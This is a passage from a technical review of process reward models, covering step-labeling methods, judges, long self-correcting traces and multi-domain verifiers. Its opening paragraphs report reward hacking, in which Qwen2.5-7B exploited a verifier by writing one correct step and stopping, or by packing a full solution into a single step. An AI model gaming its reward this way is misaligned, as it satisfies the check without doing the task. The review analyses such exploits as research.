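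Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit uPRM after about 100 training steps by writing one correct opening step and stopping. When asked for the constant c in a parabola through two given points, it wrote only that it would start by using the two points, and uPRM scored this 0.98. Gadetsky and colleagues call this milder than an empty response. The text is more sensible, but it answers the question no better. uPRM judged the step correctly, but the reward doesn't require a final answer. A format rule like ScalePRM's could fix that.

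To find out why the two verifiers failed differently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM on uPRM's labels using supervised learning. Qwen2.5-7B exploited the new PRM by putting a complete solution into a single step, and the earlier empty responses did not recur. The kind of exploit therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training procedure, although the test used only one of the three models.

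The human-label baseline that Gadetsky and colleagues trained may be unusually fragile. *Stop Summation* describes a 7B PRM, also trained on PRM800K, that guided Qwen2.5-Math-7B for about 270 steps before the model began exploiting it. That run used half their learning rate, which probably helped. Adding known answers for 10% of problems kept training stable in *Stop Summation*, but not with Gadetsky and colleagues' baseline. Their results show that uPRM is more robust than one particular supervised PRM, but don't show that human labels generally make worse rewards.

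The choice of models may also have made uPRM look better than it is. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested agreement with the majority answer and the model's own confidence, two other rewards that need no answers. Under prolonged training, every model failed except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. uPRM's clean runs were also all on Qwen2.5-Math models. The supervised PRM collapsed on these same models, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain uPRM's results, but runs on other model families would be more convincing.

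### Labels from the probability of the answer

Token probabilities can also replace Monte Carlo completions when the answer is known. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label a step by how much it shifts a model's belief towards the correct answer A and away from M plausible wrong answers B₁, …, B_M:

r = log [p(A | with step) / p(A | without step)] − (1/M) Σₘ log [p(Bₘ | with step) / p(Bₘ | without step)]

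In the cosine problem from the first section, suppose the false identity lowers the probability of the correct answer, 152, from 0.10 to 0.05 and raises the probability of the wrong answer, 28, from 0.05 to 0.30. If 28 is the only wrong answer, r = log 0.5 − log 6 = −2.48, so the step gets a low label.

The wrong-answer term is essential. In an ablation, a verifier trained with only the correct-answer term scored 15.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.5 for one trained with the full formula. Any text that resembles a solution may raise the model's probability of giving the right answer, and subtracting the change for wrong answers removes that effect.

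Lee and colleagues labeled 80,000 solutions this way with Qwen3-8B-Base and trained a 4B verifier on them. On a sample of 10,000, labeling took 84% less time than Monte Carlo estimation with eight completions per step and generated 98% fewer tokens. In the main comparison, the verifier scored 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for one trained on Monte Carlo labels. Using Monte Carlo estimates only for the first step, where the probabilities are noisiest, raised the score to 36.8. All these scores are somewhat inflated because Lee and colleagues chose the acceptance thresholds on the test data.

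These labels take less compute than Monte Carlo estimates but measure much the same thing, progress towards the answer. A wrong step gets a good label if it makes the right answer more likely. uPRM's marks are at least meant to show whether the step itself is correct.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier using known outcomes, without measuring progress. The verifier reasons in writing, marks each step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only this prediction, so the step marks improve only to the extent that checking the steps makes the prediction more accurate.

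## Labeling long reasoning traces that correct their own mistakes

Most of the verifiers described so far learned from tidy solutions of five to ten steps, in which an early mistake usually invalidates everything after it. Reasoning models write much longer traces. The 1,236 traces that He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected from models such as DeepSeek-R1 in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* average about 4,400 tokens. Such a trace can contain a mistake, a check that exposes it, and a second attempt that reaches the right answer, so labels that stop at the first error leave out the correction.

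### One trace, five sets of labels

Suppose a reasoning model works on the cosine problem from the first section, whose answer is 152. It uses the same false identity as before, but then checks the result. The trace and the completion counts are invented.

| Step | What the trace does | Labels up to the first error | Is the step valid by itself? | Is everything so far free of errors? | Labels that allow for repairs | Completions reaching 152 |
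|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reduces cos 568° to cos 208° | correct | yes | yes | correct | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | Claims cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | **incorrect** | **no** | **no** | **incorrect** | 7 of 8 |
| 3 | Rewrites cos(−28°) as cos 28° and concludes n = 28 | none | yes | **no** | **incorrect** | 7 of 8 |
| 4 | Finds that cos 208° is negative and cos 28° positive, so the identity is false | none | yes | **no** | correct | 8 of 8 |
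| 5 | Uses cos θ = cos(360° − θ) instead and gets 152 | none | yes | **no** | correct | 8 of 8 |
| 6 | Answers 152 | none | yes | **no** | correct | 8 of 8 |

Labeling up to the first error keeps two of the six steps and discards the check and the repair. A verifier trained on such data gets no examples of steps that follow a mistake, but it has to score many of them in new traces.

The Monte Carlo estimate keeps every step but doesn't detect the error at step 2. A completing model that checks its own work usually recovers from that step, so every step gets the hard label "correct". GenPRM's relative progress rule doesn't flag step 2 either, because the success rate after it is still 0.88 times the rate before it, above the threshold of 0.8. Consensus filtering would discard the whole trace, because a competent judge finds an error at step 2 and the completions reveal none.

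### What "correct" means after a mistake

Most projects delete the steps after the first error because their labels would be ambiguous. A step can be valid in itself but rest on an earlier mistake. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a dataset that omits these steps for this reason. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also covers the reverse case, in which a wrong method happens to produce the right numbers.

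*The Weakest Link Tells It All* avoids the ambiguity by labeling the solution so far instead of the individual step. Each label records whether the text up to that point contains an error, so every label after the first error is also "incorrect". This works for short solutions, but in the cosine trace it marks everything from step 2 onwards as incorrect, including the right answer.

The choice of definition also changes what a test result means. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the other contained mistakes that the model later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. Skywork's 7B PRM accepted 93% and 59%, and Math-Shepherd's accepted 79% and 27%. Yang and colleagues count each rejection as a failure. But if a label records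 whether the text contains any error, the rejections in the second set are correct, and Qwen's PRM missed the mistakes in most of those solutions.

### Two rules for the judge

Yang and colleagues wanted labels that give credit for repairs. Their prompt tells the judge to mark calculation, derivation and logical errors as wrong, and adds three rules for the remaining steps:

- **Error propagation.** A step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach.
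- **Error cessation.** A step after a mistake is correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors.
- **Final step.** The last step is correct if its answer matches the reference answer, which the judge can see, and wrong otherwise.

AURORA and ScalePRM also mark steps wrong if they build on a mistake. The rule for recovery is the new part.

One of the labeled traces compares the speeds of five runners in 11 steps. Step 5 divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. Step 6 calculates the other three runners' speeds correctly, apart from small rounding errors, but ranks the runners using the wrong speed from step 5, so the judge marks the whole step wrong. Step 8 is presented as a recheck of the calculations, but it divides 2.5 by 4 and concludes that everything is correct. Step 9 identifies the mistake. The judge marks steps 5 to 8 wrong and steps 9 to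 11 correct, whereas labeling to the first error would have stopped at step 5. Step 8 is a useful example for a verifier because it looks like a careful check but repeats the mistake.

To get traces with sensible steps, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on about 2,000 long traces that a language model had split into steps by meaning. The problems came from MATH and from AIME competitions between 1983 and 2023. The team used o1, OpenAI's full-size reasoning model of 2024, for labeling. The dataset has 1.7 million samples, which appear to be steps rather than solutions.

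Human annotators then checked the labels, accepting one only if both the verdict and the judge's explanation were reasonable. They accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The annotators saw the judge's reasoning before deciding, which probably made them more likely to agree. Mistakes also add up over a long trace. Traces average 13 steps on MATH-500 and 26 on AIME 2024, so if o1's mistakes were independent, it would label about 61% of MATH-500 traces and 38% of AIME 2024 traces without error.

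### Does the recovery rule help?

The 7B verifier trained on these labels chose among 64 solutions per problem and also judged individual steps:

| Verifier | MATH-500, Best-of-64 | AIME 2024, Best-of-64 | F1 on individual steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRM800K | 71.2% | 13.3% | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 77.6% | 16.7% | 0.768 |
| Math-Shepherd's 7B PRM | 77.8% | 26.7% | 0.523 |
| Yang and colleagues' verifier | **81.6%** | **26.7%** | **0.828** |

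The step F1 here measures how well a verifier identifies correct steps, and is unrelated to ProcessBench F1. The published precision and recall figures imply that at most 62% of the test steps are correct, so a verifier that approved every step would score up to 0.76. The first two verifiers hardly improve on that. The new verifier improves on it by more, but o1 also helped label the test set, which favors a verifier trained on o1's labels.

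Best-of-64 is a weak test of the new rules. It uses only the last step's score, and the training label for that step is whether the answer matches the reference. The comparison therefore mostly tests how well each verifier predicts whether the final answer is correct.

Yang and colleagues tested the value of the later steps more directly by cutting the same traces off at the first error. They also trained a verifier on truncated traces with extra data, so that it had as many labels as the one trained on full traces.

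| Training data | MATH-500, Best-of-16 | MATH-500, Best-of-64 | AIME 2024, Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 77.6% | 79.2% | 23.3% |
| Same traces, up to the first error | 77.4% | 78.0% | 20.0% |
| More traces, up to the first error | 78.8% | 79.2% | 16.7% |

With equal numbers of labels, truncation does as well as labeling everything on MATH-500, and the differences on AIME amount to one or two of 30 problems. This is surprising, because truncation removes the final step of every trace that contains an earlier mistake. That leaves few examples of wrong final steps, and Best-of-N relies on the final step. Labeling everything seems to help mainly because each trace supplies more labels. Yang and colleagues did not test the truncated verifiers on individual steps, where training on recoveries should matter most.

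Recoveries may also be too rare to have a large effect. *First Try Matters* (2025) analyzed eight reasoning models on five math benchmarks and found that their reflections mostly confirm an earlier conclusion instead of correcting it.

The new verifier has a clearer lead on a harder test. A 1.5B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote 32 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem, and Yang and colleagues selected ten per problem, with at most two correct. The verifier picked a correct solution for 16 of the 30 problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did so for 11. The verifier did this even though the traces came from an unfamiliar model and were split into steps by a simple rule.

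Labels from o1 also worked better than Monte Carlo estimates on the same traces. Estimating nearly a million steps with eight completions each took 23,040 hours on A100 processors, or about 83 seconds per step. The verifier trained on these estimates scored 76.0% on MATH-500 with Best-of-64, compared with 78.6% for the one trained on o1's labels. When the solutions came from a Llama model, the gap widened, with scores of 43.6% and 51.8%. The Monte Carlo labels also depended heavily on which model wrote the completions. Hard labels from two models matched on only 79% of steps, and they matched less often on longer traces.

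### Discounting completions that repair the step

The judge that Xie and colleagues use to clean Monte Carlo labels addresses the problem with step 2 of the cosine trace. If all seven successful completions begin by rejecting the false identity, they now count as failures, and the step's hard label changes to "incorrect". The labeled solutions are ordinary ones by Qwen2.5 models, so the method has not been tried on long traces that correct their own mistakes.

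In principle, the judge only has to detect a correction, but the published prompt has it decide whether the step is correct, using the completion as evidence. The judge can therefore reject a step because it recognizes the error on its own, so some of the benefit may come from ordinary judging. With about a million steps and eight completions per step, the judge could have up to eight million completions to check, which explains the choice of a 7B model.

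The verifier then revises its own labels in three rounds and retrains after each one. Its score replaces a label if the two differ by more than a threshold, which falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. For example, a sound step is labeled 0 if every completion from it failed, but if the verifier scores the step 0.9, its label becomes 0.9. However, if the verifier has learned to give the false identity a high score, that score replaces a correct label of 0.

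In their own check of the labels, Xie and colleagues found that, with the completing model they used, the judge's correction raised agreement with human labels only from 67% to 69% of steps. This contradicts their claim that few wrong labels remain after the correction, which is their reason for arguing that a large disagreement usually means the label is wrong.

The reported gain of up to 27 points is the difference between the first and third rows below. The baseline is the same 7B model trained on the same 128,000 solutions with uncorrected Monte Carlo labels.

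| Verifier | First errors found | Sound solutions passed | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Monte Carlo labels | 20% | 71% | 30.4 |
| After the judge's correction | 35% | 72% | 44.3 |
| After three rounds of revision | 47% | 74% | 57.4 |
| *Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B* | 63% | 89% | 73.5 |

This baseline is low. Zhang and colleagues' PRM scored 40.1 with raw Monte Carlo labels, though on more data. The judge and the revisions each contribute about half of the gain. However, the published accuracies imply an F1 of about 47 for the second row, which would give the judge a somewhat larger share.

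Nearly all of the improvement comes from finding more errors, as one would expect from the judge, which only lowers labels. The revisions were supposed to correct the labels of sound steps that the completions had marked wrong, but they added only 2 points to the share of sound solutions passed, compared with 12 points to the share of first errors found.

### ReasonFlux-PRM and the final response

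DeepSeek-R1 and similar models produce a long thinking trace followed by a short, orderly response. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, use the response to help score the trace. Instead of a label of correct or incorrect, each thinking step gets a score with three components:

- **Alignment** measures how similar the step is in meaning to the corresponding step of the final response, using text embeddings.
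- **Quality** is GPT-4o's judgment of the step's soundness, given the problem, the earlier steps and the final response.
- **Coherence** measures how similar the step is to the one before it, compared with steps from unrelated traces.

A softmax turns the three scores into weights, so the highest score counts most. Suppose the false identity gets 0.9 for alignment, 0.1 for quality and 0.8 for coherence. The weighted score is 0.71, while a plain average would be 0.60. GPT-4o's objection therefore has the least influence when the other two scores are high, which could easily happen for a step that is relevant but false.

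The trace as a whole gets another score. GPT-4o extracts the trace's strategy as a template, a second model uses the template to solve the problem several times, and the score is the share of correct answers. This score also depends on how GPT-4o interprets the trace, but each attempt is checked against the known answer. The 7B verifier was trained on 10,000 traces and their responses to predict both kinds of score.

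Zou and colleagues first used it to choose training data. Each method in the table selected 1,000 of 59,000 traces written by Gemini, except for the human selection, which is an existing curated set. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each selection.

| Who or what chose the traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
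| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from the thinking traces | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from the responses only | 36.7% | 26.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% | 45.5% |
| People | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% | 46.7% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | **40.0%** | **33.3%** | **84.8%** | **47.5%** | **51.4%** |

The older PRM chose slightly better data without using the thinking traces, which suggests it could not score them reliably. ReasonFlux-PRM's advantage seems to depend heavily on the score for the whole trace. When Zou and colleagues reduced that score's weight to 0.1, accuracy fell to 26.7% on AIME 2024 and 6.7% on AIME 2025. The results in the last row may also slightly overstate ReasonFlux-PRM's performance, because no single weight in this ablation reproduces them all. The 40.0% on AIME 2024 came with a weight of 0.8, and the 84.8% on MATH-500 came with a weight of 1.

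In reinforcement learning, Zou and colleagues combined the verifier's score with a reward for the right answer. Averaged over the same four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 36.4%, compared with 32.6% with the answer reward alone and 33.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached 61.3%, compared with 56.3% and 58.5% respectively. For Best-of-N, they report an average gain of 6.3%, and the verifier's choices kept improving with more samples while older PRMs' choices levelled off. None of these three experiments tests whether the verifier can find a particular mistake.

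### What judges get wrong on long traces

The results for judges on DeltaBench are less encouraging than the 96.3% that Yang and colleagues measured for o1. To build the benchmark, He and colleagues selected traces whose results had failed automatic checks, and graduates in the relevant subjects marked which sections contained errors. A section covers one sub-task and may contain many steps. GPT-4-turbo had the best F1, 40.8, when asked to list every faulty section. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4, o1-preview 27.0 and o1-mini 19.9, although o1-mini did very well on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 29.2. The traces also cover programming and science, where step verifiers have other weaknesses.

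The two results come from different tests, so they conflict less than they seem to. In Yang and colleagues' check, o1 had the reference answer, the traces came from a 7B model working on mathematics, and correct steps counted towards o1's accuracy. DeltaBench gives credit only for finding errors. The judges it tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models would probably score higher, but the mistakes those judges made are still worth looking for.

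Some models, especially smaller ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved the problem instead of judging the trace. Others, including o1-preview, often assumed the trace was right. Judges found calculation errors more easily than badly chosen strategies, and did worse as traces grew longer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models, which is a reason not to let one model both write the traces and label them.

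Judges also flag sound reasoning. On average, only 37% of the sections GPT-4-turbo flagged in a trace contained an error. Some of these false alarms may be abandoned attempts, such as a valid substitution that a model tries and then drops because it doesn't help. DeltaBench's annotators marked correctness and usefulness separately, and judged 27% of the reasoning to be redundant. He and colleagues do not report how often judges confused unhelpful reasoning with incorrect reasoning.

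The prompts can contribute to this confusion. Xie and colleagues' prompt includes a "misleading direction" among the flaws that a later correction may reveal, so a judge could mark a valid dead end as incorrect. Yang and colleagues' prompt lists only real errors but has no rule for guesses. "Perhaps n = 28, so let me check" contains no false claim, yet a judge could label it wrong because 28 is the wrong answer. A verifier trained on such labels would penalize exploration, and a model trained against that verifier might stop testing its guesses.

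Error cessation carries the opposite risk, because an apparent correction can itself be a mistake. "Wait, that's wrong" may precede the rejection of a correct step, and a judge that doesn't check carefully could label the rejection as a repair. The final-step rule also causes a problem when two mistakes cancel out. It labels the last step correct because its answer matches, even though the step builds on both mistakes.

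*The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes judging only the claims that a trace still relies on. These claims form a graph that links each conclusion to the claims it came from, and retracted claims are removed. In the cosine example, the graph contains an error after steps 2 and 3. Step 4 removes the false identity and the conclusion n = 28, so the predicted chance of an error should fall, and the step gets credit for the repair. An abandoned attempt would also drop out of the graph. Nobody has tested this on real traces, and a model would first have to identify which claims each trace has retracted, which could introduce new labeling errors.

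## VersaPRM and later tests outside mathematics

Nearly all the verifiers described so far check mathematical reasoning, where recalculating a step often exposes a mistake. In law or biology, a step may depend on a fact that the labeling model can't calculate and may not have learned. A small team of annotators couldn't check such facts across many subjects.

### How VersaPRM labels fourteen subjects

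In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published the first open set of step labels covering many subjects. They took 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects from physics to philosophy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and 84,098 remained after the team removed those that were too long or had no readable answer. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model that also does not reason at length, then looked for the first bad step in each solution. As in AURORA, the judge saw the reference answer.

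The prompt defines a step as bad if it is incorrect, off-topic or hard to verify, or if it leads to a dead end. But it also defines a logical approach as good even if it goes in the wrong direction, so a sensible approach that fails is hard to classify. The labels therefore mix correctness with clarity and progress. The judge found a bad step in 56% of the solutions.

Zeng and colleagues checked the labels by reading 90 solutions themselves. They agreed with the label on 83% of the solutions labeled error-free and 70% of those labeled as containing an error. They estimate that about 75% of all the solutions are labeled correctly, but with a sample this small, the margin of error is about nine points either way. They don't describe themselves as specialists in law, medicine or any other subject.

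They also tried a simpler prompt, without the definitions or the reference answer. Agreement on the solutions first labeled error-free fell from 83% to 7%, so the judge must have rejected at least 23 of the 25 that the readers had found sound. Because the definitions and the reference answer were removed together, it is unclear which removal mattered more. The result is odd because Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later model of the same size, passed 94% of sound solutions when the R-PRM team tested it on ProcessBench.

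### What VersaPRM gained

Zeng and colleagues mainly tested verifiers by weighted majority voting. Each sampled solution counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the verifier's score for that solution, which is the score of its worst step. One solution with a score of 0.7 therefore outweighs three that share another answer and score 0.2 each.

Verifiers trained only on mathematics helped little in other subjects. The table shows the results with 16 solutions per question. Zeng and colleagues say the Qwen verifier was trained on PRM800K's human labels.

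| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with the Qwen verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6% | +0.4 | +0.7 |

VersaPRM did better than the mathematics-only verifiers in every subject. In law, its reported gain over majority voting was 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen verifier. VersaPRM even helped slightly when DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, wrote the law solutions.

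Training on a variety of subjects helped VersaPRM. Its training and test questions came from the same benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and the same model wrote the solutions to both, so it might simply have become familiar with the format. To check, Zeng and colleagues trained one verifier on only the mathematics part of their data and another on a random sample of the same size. The verifier trained on the random sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics. They also had the 70B model insert 73,829 mistakes into correct solutions, but training on these brought no significant improvement.

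The baselines for VersaPRM in these tests had not been trained on law or biology. A fairer baseline would be trained on the same solutions, but with labels showing only whether each final answer was correct.

### The case against step labels

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, ran that comparison. They trained four kinds of verifier from the same base model, a 14B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using VersaPRM's solutions and labels:

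- **Discriminative, whole solution.** It gives the solution one score and learns from whether the final answer is right.
- **Discriminative, step by step.** It scores every step and takes the lowest score, as VersaPRM does.
- **Generative, whole solution.** It writes an analysis and then answers yes or no.
- **Generative, step by step.** It follows ThinkPRM's format.

QwQ-32B wrote the training texts for the two generative verifiers. A filter kept a text for the whole-solution verifier if its verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, which left 171,780 examples. For the step-by-step verifier, QwQ-32B's verdicts also had to match the Llama judge's step labels, which left 94,156 examples.

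In mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, step labels helped the discriminative verifier and the generative verifiers did better still, much as earlier work would suggest. But across the 14 subjects, the two discriminative verifiers tied, the generative whole-solution verifier was clearly the best, and the generative step-by-step verifier came last. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with two other base models. On tests in medicine and law, both generative verifiers beat the discriminative ones, but the step-by-step version never clearly led. Writing verdicts step by step can still help outside mathematics, since ThinkPRM, trained on human labels, had beaten a discriminative PRM in physics and programming.

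The tie between the discriminative verifiers casts the most doubt on VersaPRM. If known answers alone train an equally good verifier, much of VersaPRM's advantage may come from learning the subjects, and little from the judge's step labels. But the tests measured only whether a verifier recognized or selected right answers, not whether it could find the bad step, which a whole-solution verifier can't do.

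Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness of step-by-step verifiers: errors accumulate over long solutions, and the step labels are noisy.

### How step errors add up

Suppose that a verifier wrongly rejects each sound step with probability e, that its mistakes are independent, and that one rejection sinks the solution. It then rejects a sound solution of T steps with probability

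1 − (1 − e)ᵀ

| Steps in a sound solution | Rejected if e = 1% | Rejected if e = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% |

The verifier can wrongly reject at most one sound step in 200 if it is to reject fewer than a tenth of sound 20-step solutions. A 5% error rate is realistic for a mediocre PRM. ProcessBench solutions average 7.1 steps, and the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Monte Carlo labels passed 64.7% of the sound ones, which implies an error rate of about 6% per step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passed 88.8%, which implies a rate of 1.7%.

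The effect of false alarms depends on how a verifier combines its step scores. If it takes the lowest score, a single false alarm can decide the result. Multiplying the scores is harsher, since twenty steps that each score 0.95 have a product of only 0.36. Averaging is more forgiving. If one of twenty steps scores 0.1 and the rest score 0.95, the average is still 0.91. But this is true whether the low-scoring step is sound or wrong, so averaging hides single mistakes along with false alarms. If the verifier uses only the last step's score, only a false alarm on that step can affect the result.

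Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between the four methods, though using the lowest score worked slightly better. Zeng and colleagues also preferred the lowest score to the average and the last step. These results suggest that accumulated false alarms were not the main problem, since averaging should have helped if they were.

One reason it didn't may be that choosing among many solutions tolerates some verifier errors. If 8 of 16 candidates are correct and each has 20 steps, a verifier that misjudges 5% of steps rejects all eight only 3% of the time. Errors do more damage when a verifier must accept or reject a single solution, or reward each one in reinforcement learning.

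The independence assumption also exaggerates the problem. A verifier that makes errors on an unfamiliar topic will probably reject several sound steps in the same solution, but the first rejection is enough to reject the whole solution. Suppose it rejects 41% of sound steps in a tenth of the solutions and 1% in the rest. The overall rate is still 5%, but the share of sound 20-step solutions it rejects falls from 64% to 26%.

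Lee and colleagues prove a related result that allows for some correlation. They show that the expected squared error in the logarithm of a step-by-step verifier's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For whole-solution verifiers, they prove a bound that doesn't depend on length, but they assume a limit on the variance of those verifiers' errors, so the result can't establish that a single verdict on 40 steps is as reliable as one on five.

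Their measurements support the length explanation better for the generative verifier than for the discriminative one. As solutions grew longer, both step-by-step verifiers became worse, relative to the whole-solution verifiers, at recognizing right answers. The table shows how the gain over majority voting varied across the 14 subjects.

| Verifier | Correlation between solution length and gain | Seconds per solution |
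|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, whole solution | 0.32 | 0.0005 |
| Discriminative, step by step | −0.06 | 0.0005 |
| Generative, whole solution | 0.40 | 0.0571 |
| Generative, step by step | −0.61 | 0.0306 |

Only the last correlation is clearly different from zero, because with just 14 subjects that requires a value above about 0.53 or below about −0.53.

Lee and colleagues also tested verifiers on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, about 15% of the total. Whole-solution verifiers accepted these more reliably than PRMs did, and Lee and colleagues conclude that PRMs miss recoveries from earlier mistakes. Yet Zhang and colleagues gave PRMs credit for finding the errors in these solutions. The larger PRMs did worse than the smaller ones on Lee and colleagues' test, which could mean that they noticed more of the errors.

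### How much of the trouble comes from the labels

To study label noise, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of PRM800K's human step labels and retrained the verifiers. The discriminative PRM's performance fell sharply, while the generative PRM was more robust.

Randomly flipping step labels is a severe test. If each label has a 10% chance of flipping, only 35% of correct ten-step solutions keep all their labels intact. A real judge's mistakes are less random, since it tends to misjudge the same kinds of steps. The experiment shows that noise can damage a discriminative PRM, but it doesn't measure how much damage the Llama judge's labels did. The manual check of VersaPRM's data is more direct evidence that the noise is substantial, since about a quarter of the solutions had a wrong label.

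Lee and colleagues attribute the generative PRM's problem to the filter on its training data. The filter keeps a solution only if QwQ-32B's verdicts match the Llama judge's labels on every step up to the first error, so it is more likely to discard long solutions. If the two models had an independent 95% chance of agreeing on each step, the filter would keep 77% of five-step solutions but only 36% of 20-step ones. The verifier then trains mostly on short solutions but has to judge long ones.

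They measured this shift with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the lengths in one set would have to change to match those in another. The distance between the training and test solutions was 0.2 before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the whole-solution verifier and 3.1 for the step-by-step one. The step-by-step verifier tended to gain less over majority voting in subjects with larger shifts (a correlation of −0.63). But long solutions could explain both patterns, because they are harder to judge and more likely to fail the filter.

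Lee and colleagues tried to fix the problem by relabeling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and also tried a looser filter. More solutions passed the filter, but the length shift remained and the verifier did not improve. This is evidence that bad labels are not the whole explanation, although Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been a much better judge.

### Two kinds of consensus in biology

In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the reliable labels without consulting experts. The questions in their data are about gene experiments, such as whether suppressing the gene ABCF1 in a line of liver cells changes the activity of the gene ARCN1. The data include the true answers but no expert judgments of the reasoning.

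Qwen3-4B wrote 351,000 solutions with 4.2 million steps. Six sources labeled each step, and the majority decided. Three were Qwen3-32B with different prompts, each containing the true answer, and three were Monte Carlo estimates from smaller Qwen3 models. Chan and colleagues then computed two measures for each step:

- **Self-consensus** is 1 minus the variance of the six labels. It is 1 if all six agree, 0.86 if one dissents and 0.75 if they split evenly.
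- **Neighborhood consensus** is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps in the data. In one version, those steps must also concern biologically similar genes.

The second measure depends only on whether the sources agree about the neighbors, so a step labeled correct would pass even if the sources had unanimously labeled every neighbor incorrect. And because all the sources are Qwen3 models, they could all make the same mistake, as in other forms of consensus filtering.

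The trained 4B verifier chose among eight solutions per question. The F1 scores below are for the final answers and are averaged over four cell lines and two question types.

| Method of choosing an answer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Single solution | 55.1 |
| Majority vote | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted as a judge | 50.7 |
| VersaPRM | 57.2 |
| New verifier, with Qwen3-32B as labeling model | 68.5 |
| New verifier, with Qwen3-4B as labeling model | 68.6 |

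The new verifier outscored its judge by almost 18 points, and replacing the judge with a model one-eighth the size made no difference. Both results suggest that the verifier learned mainly from the known answers, which were used in every label, and little from the judge's skill. The comparison does not answer Lee and colleagues' objection, because it includes no verifier trained on those answers alone.

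The two kinds of consensus contributed little to this result, because the 68.5 came from training on all the labels. Selecting 100,000 solutions with a balanced mix of high and low consensus gave about 64.5 on a cell line left out of training, compared with 64.0 for the full set, so selection usefully reduced the amount of data but barely improved quality. On a separate task, linking gene variants to diseases, selection raised accuracy from 83.4% to 84.5%, a difference of about three questions. In one version of that test, a verifier trained only on labels with low consensus of both kinds scored 89.5, while one trained only on labels with high consensus of both kinds scored 86.1. If consensus reliably identified good labels, the high-consensus verifier should have scored higher.

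### Steps that run code

Scientific work often uses tools, which offer another way to check a step. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had strong language models use web searches and Python programs to solve about 17,800 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. Whenever a model called a tool, the pipeline ran it and returned the real output before the model continued.

The labels come from two automatic checks. The first marks a tool step wrong if the program crashes or takes more than five minutes, or if the search finds nothing. The second applies a version of Monte Carlo estimation to the remaining steps. During the completions, a language model also judges whether the solution chose the right tool, gave it the right inputs and interpreted the output properly. One figure caption mentions "expert-AI collaborative filtering", but the described procedure involves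 no experts.

Sci-PRM, an 8B verifier trained on these labels, had an F1 of 0.77 for recognizing correct steps in a held-out test set, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.76. The test set's labels come from the same pipeline as the training labels. On steps without tools, Sci-PRM scored 0.83, but a verifier that accepted every step would score 0.87, because 78% of them are labeled correct. Steps with tools are a better test, because only 27% are labeled correct and accepting every step would score 0.43. Sci-PRM scored 0.56 on those steps, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash.

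Sci-PRM's practical advantage is speed. Some scientific programs depend on slow outside services, such as protein databases. On one set of molecular problems, a model that could run the code judged steps with 86% accuracy but took 283 seconds per case. Sci-PRM reached 76% in under a second without running it. Sci-PRM can also catch a false citation. In one case, a search result attached the identifier of a real paper on water vapor to the title of a paper on southern winds. Sci-PRM detected the mismatch, while Qwen3-VL-32B and a Gemini model accepted the citation.

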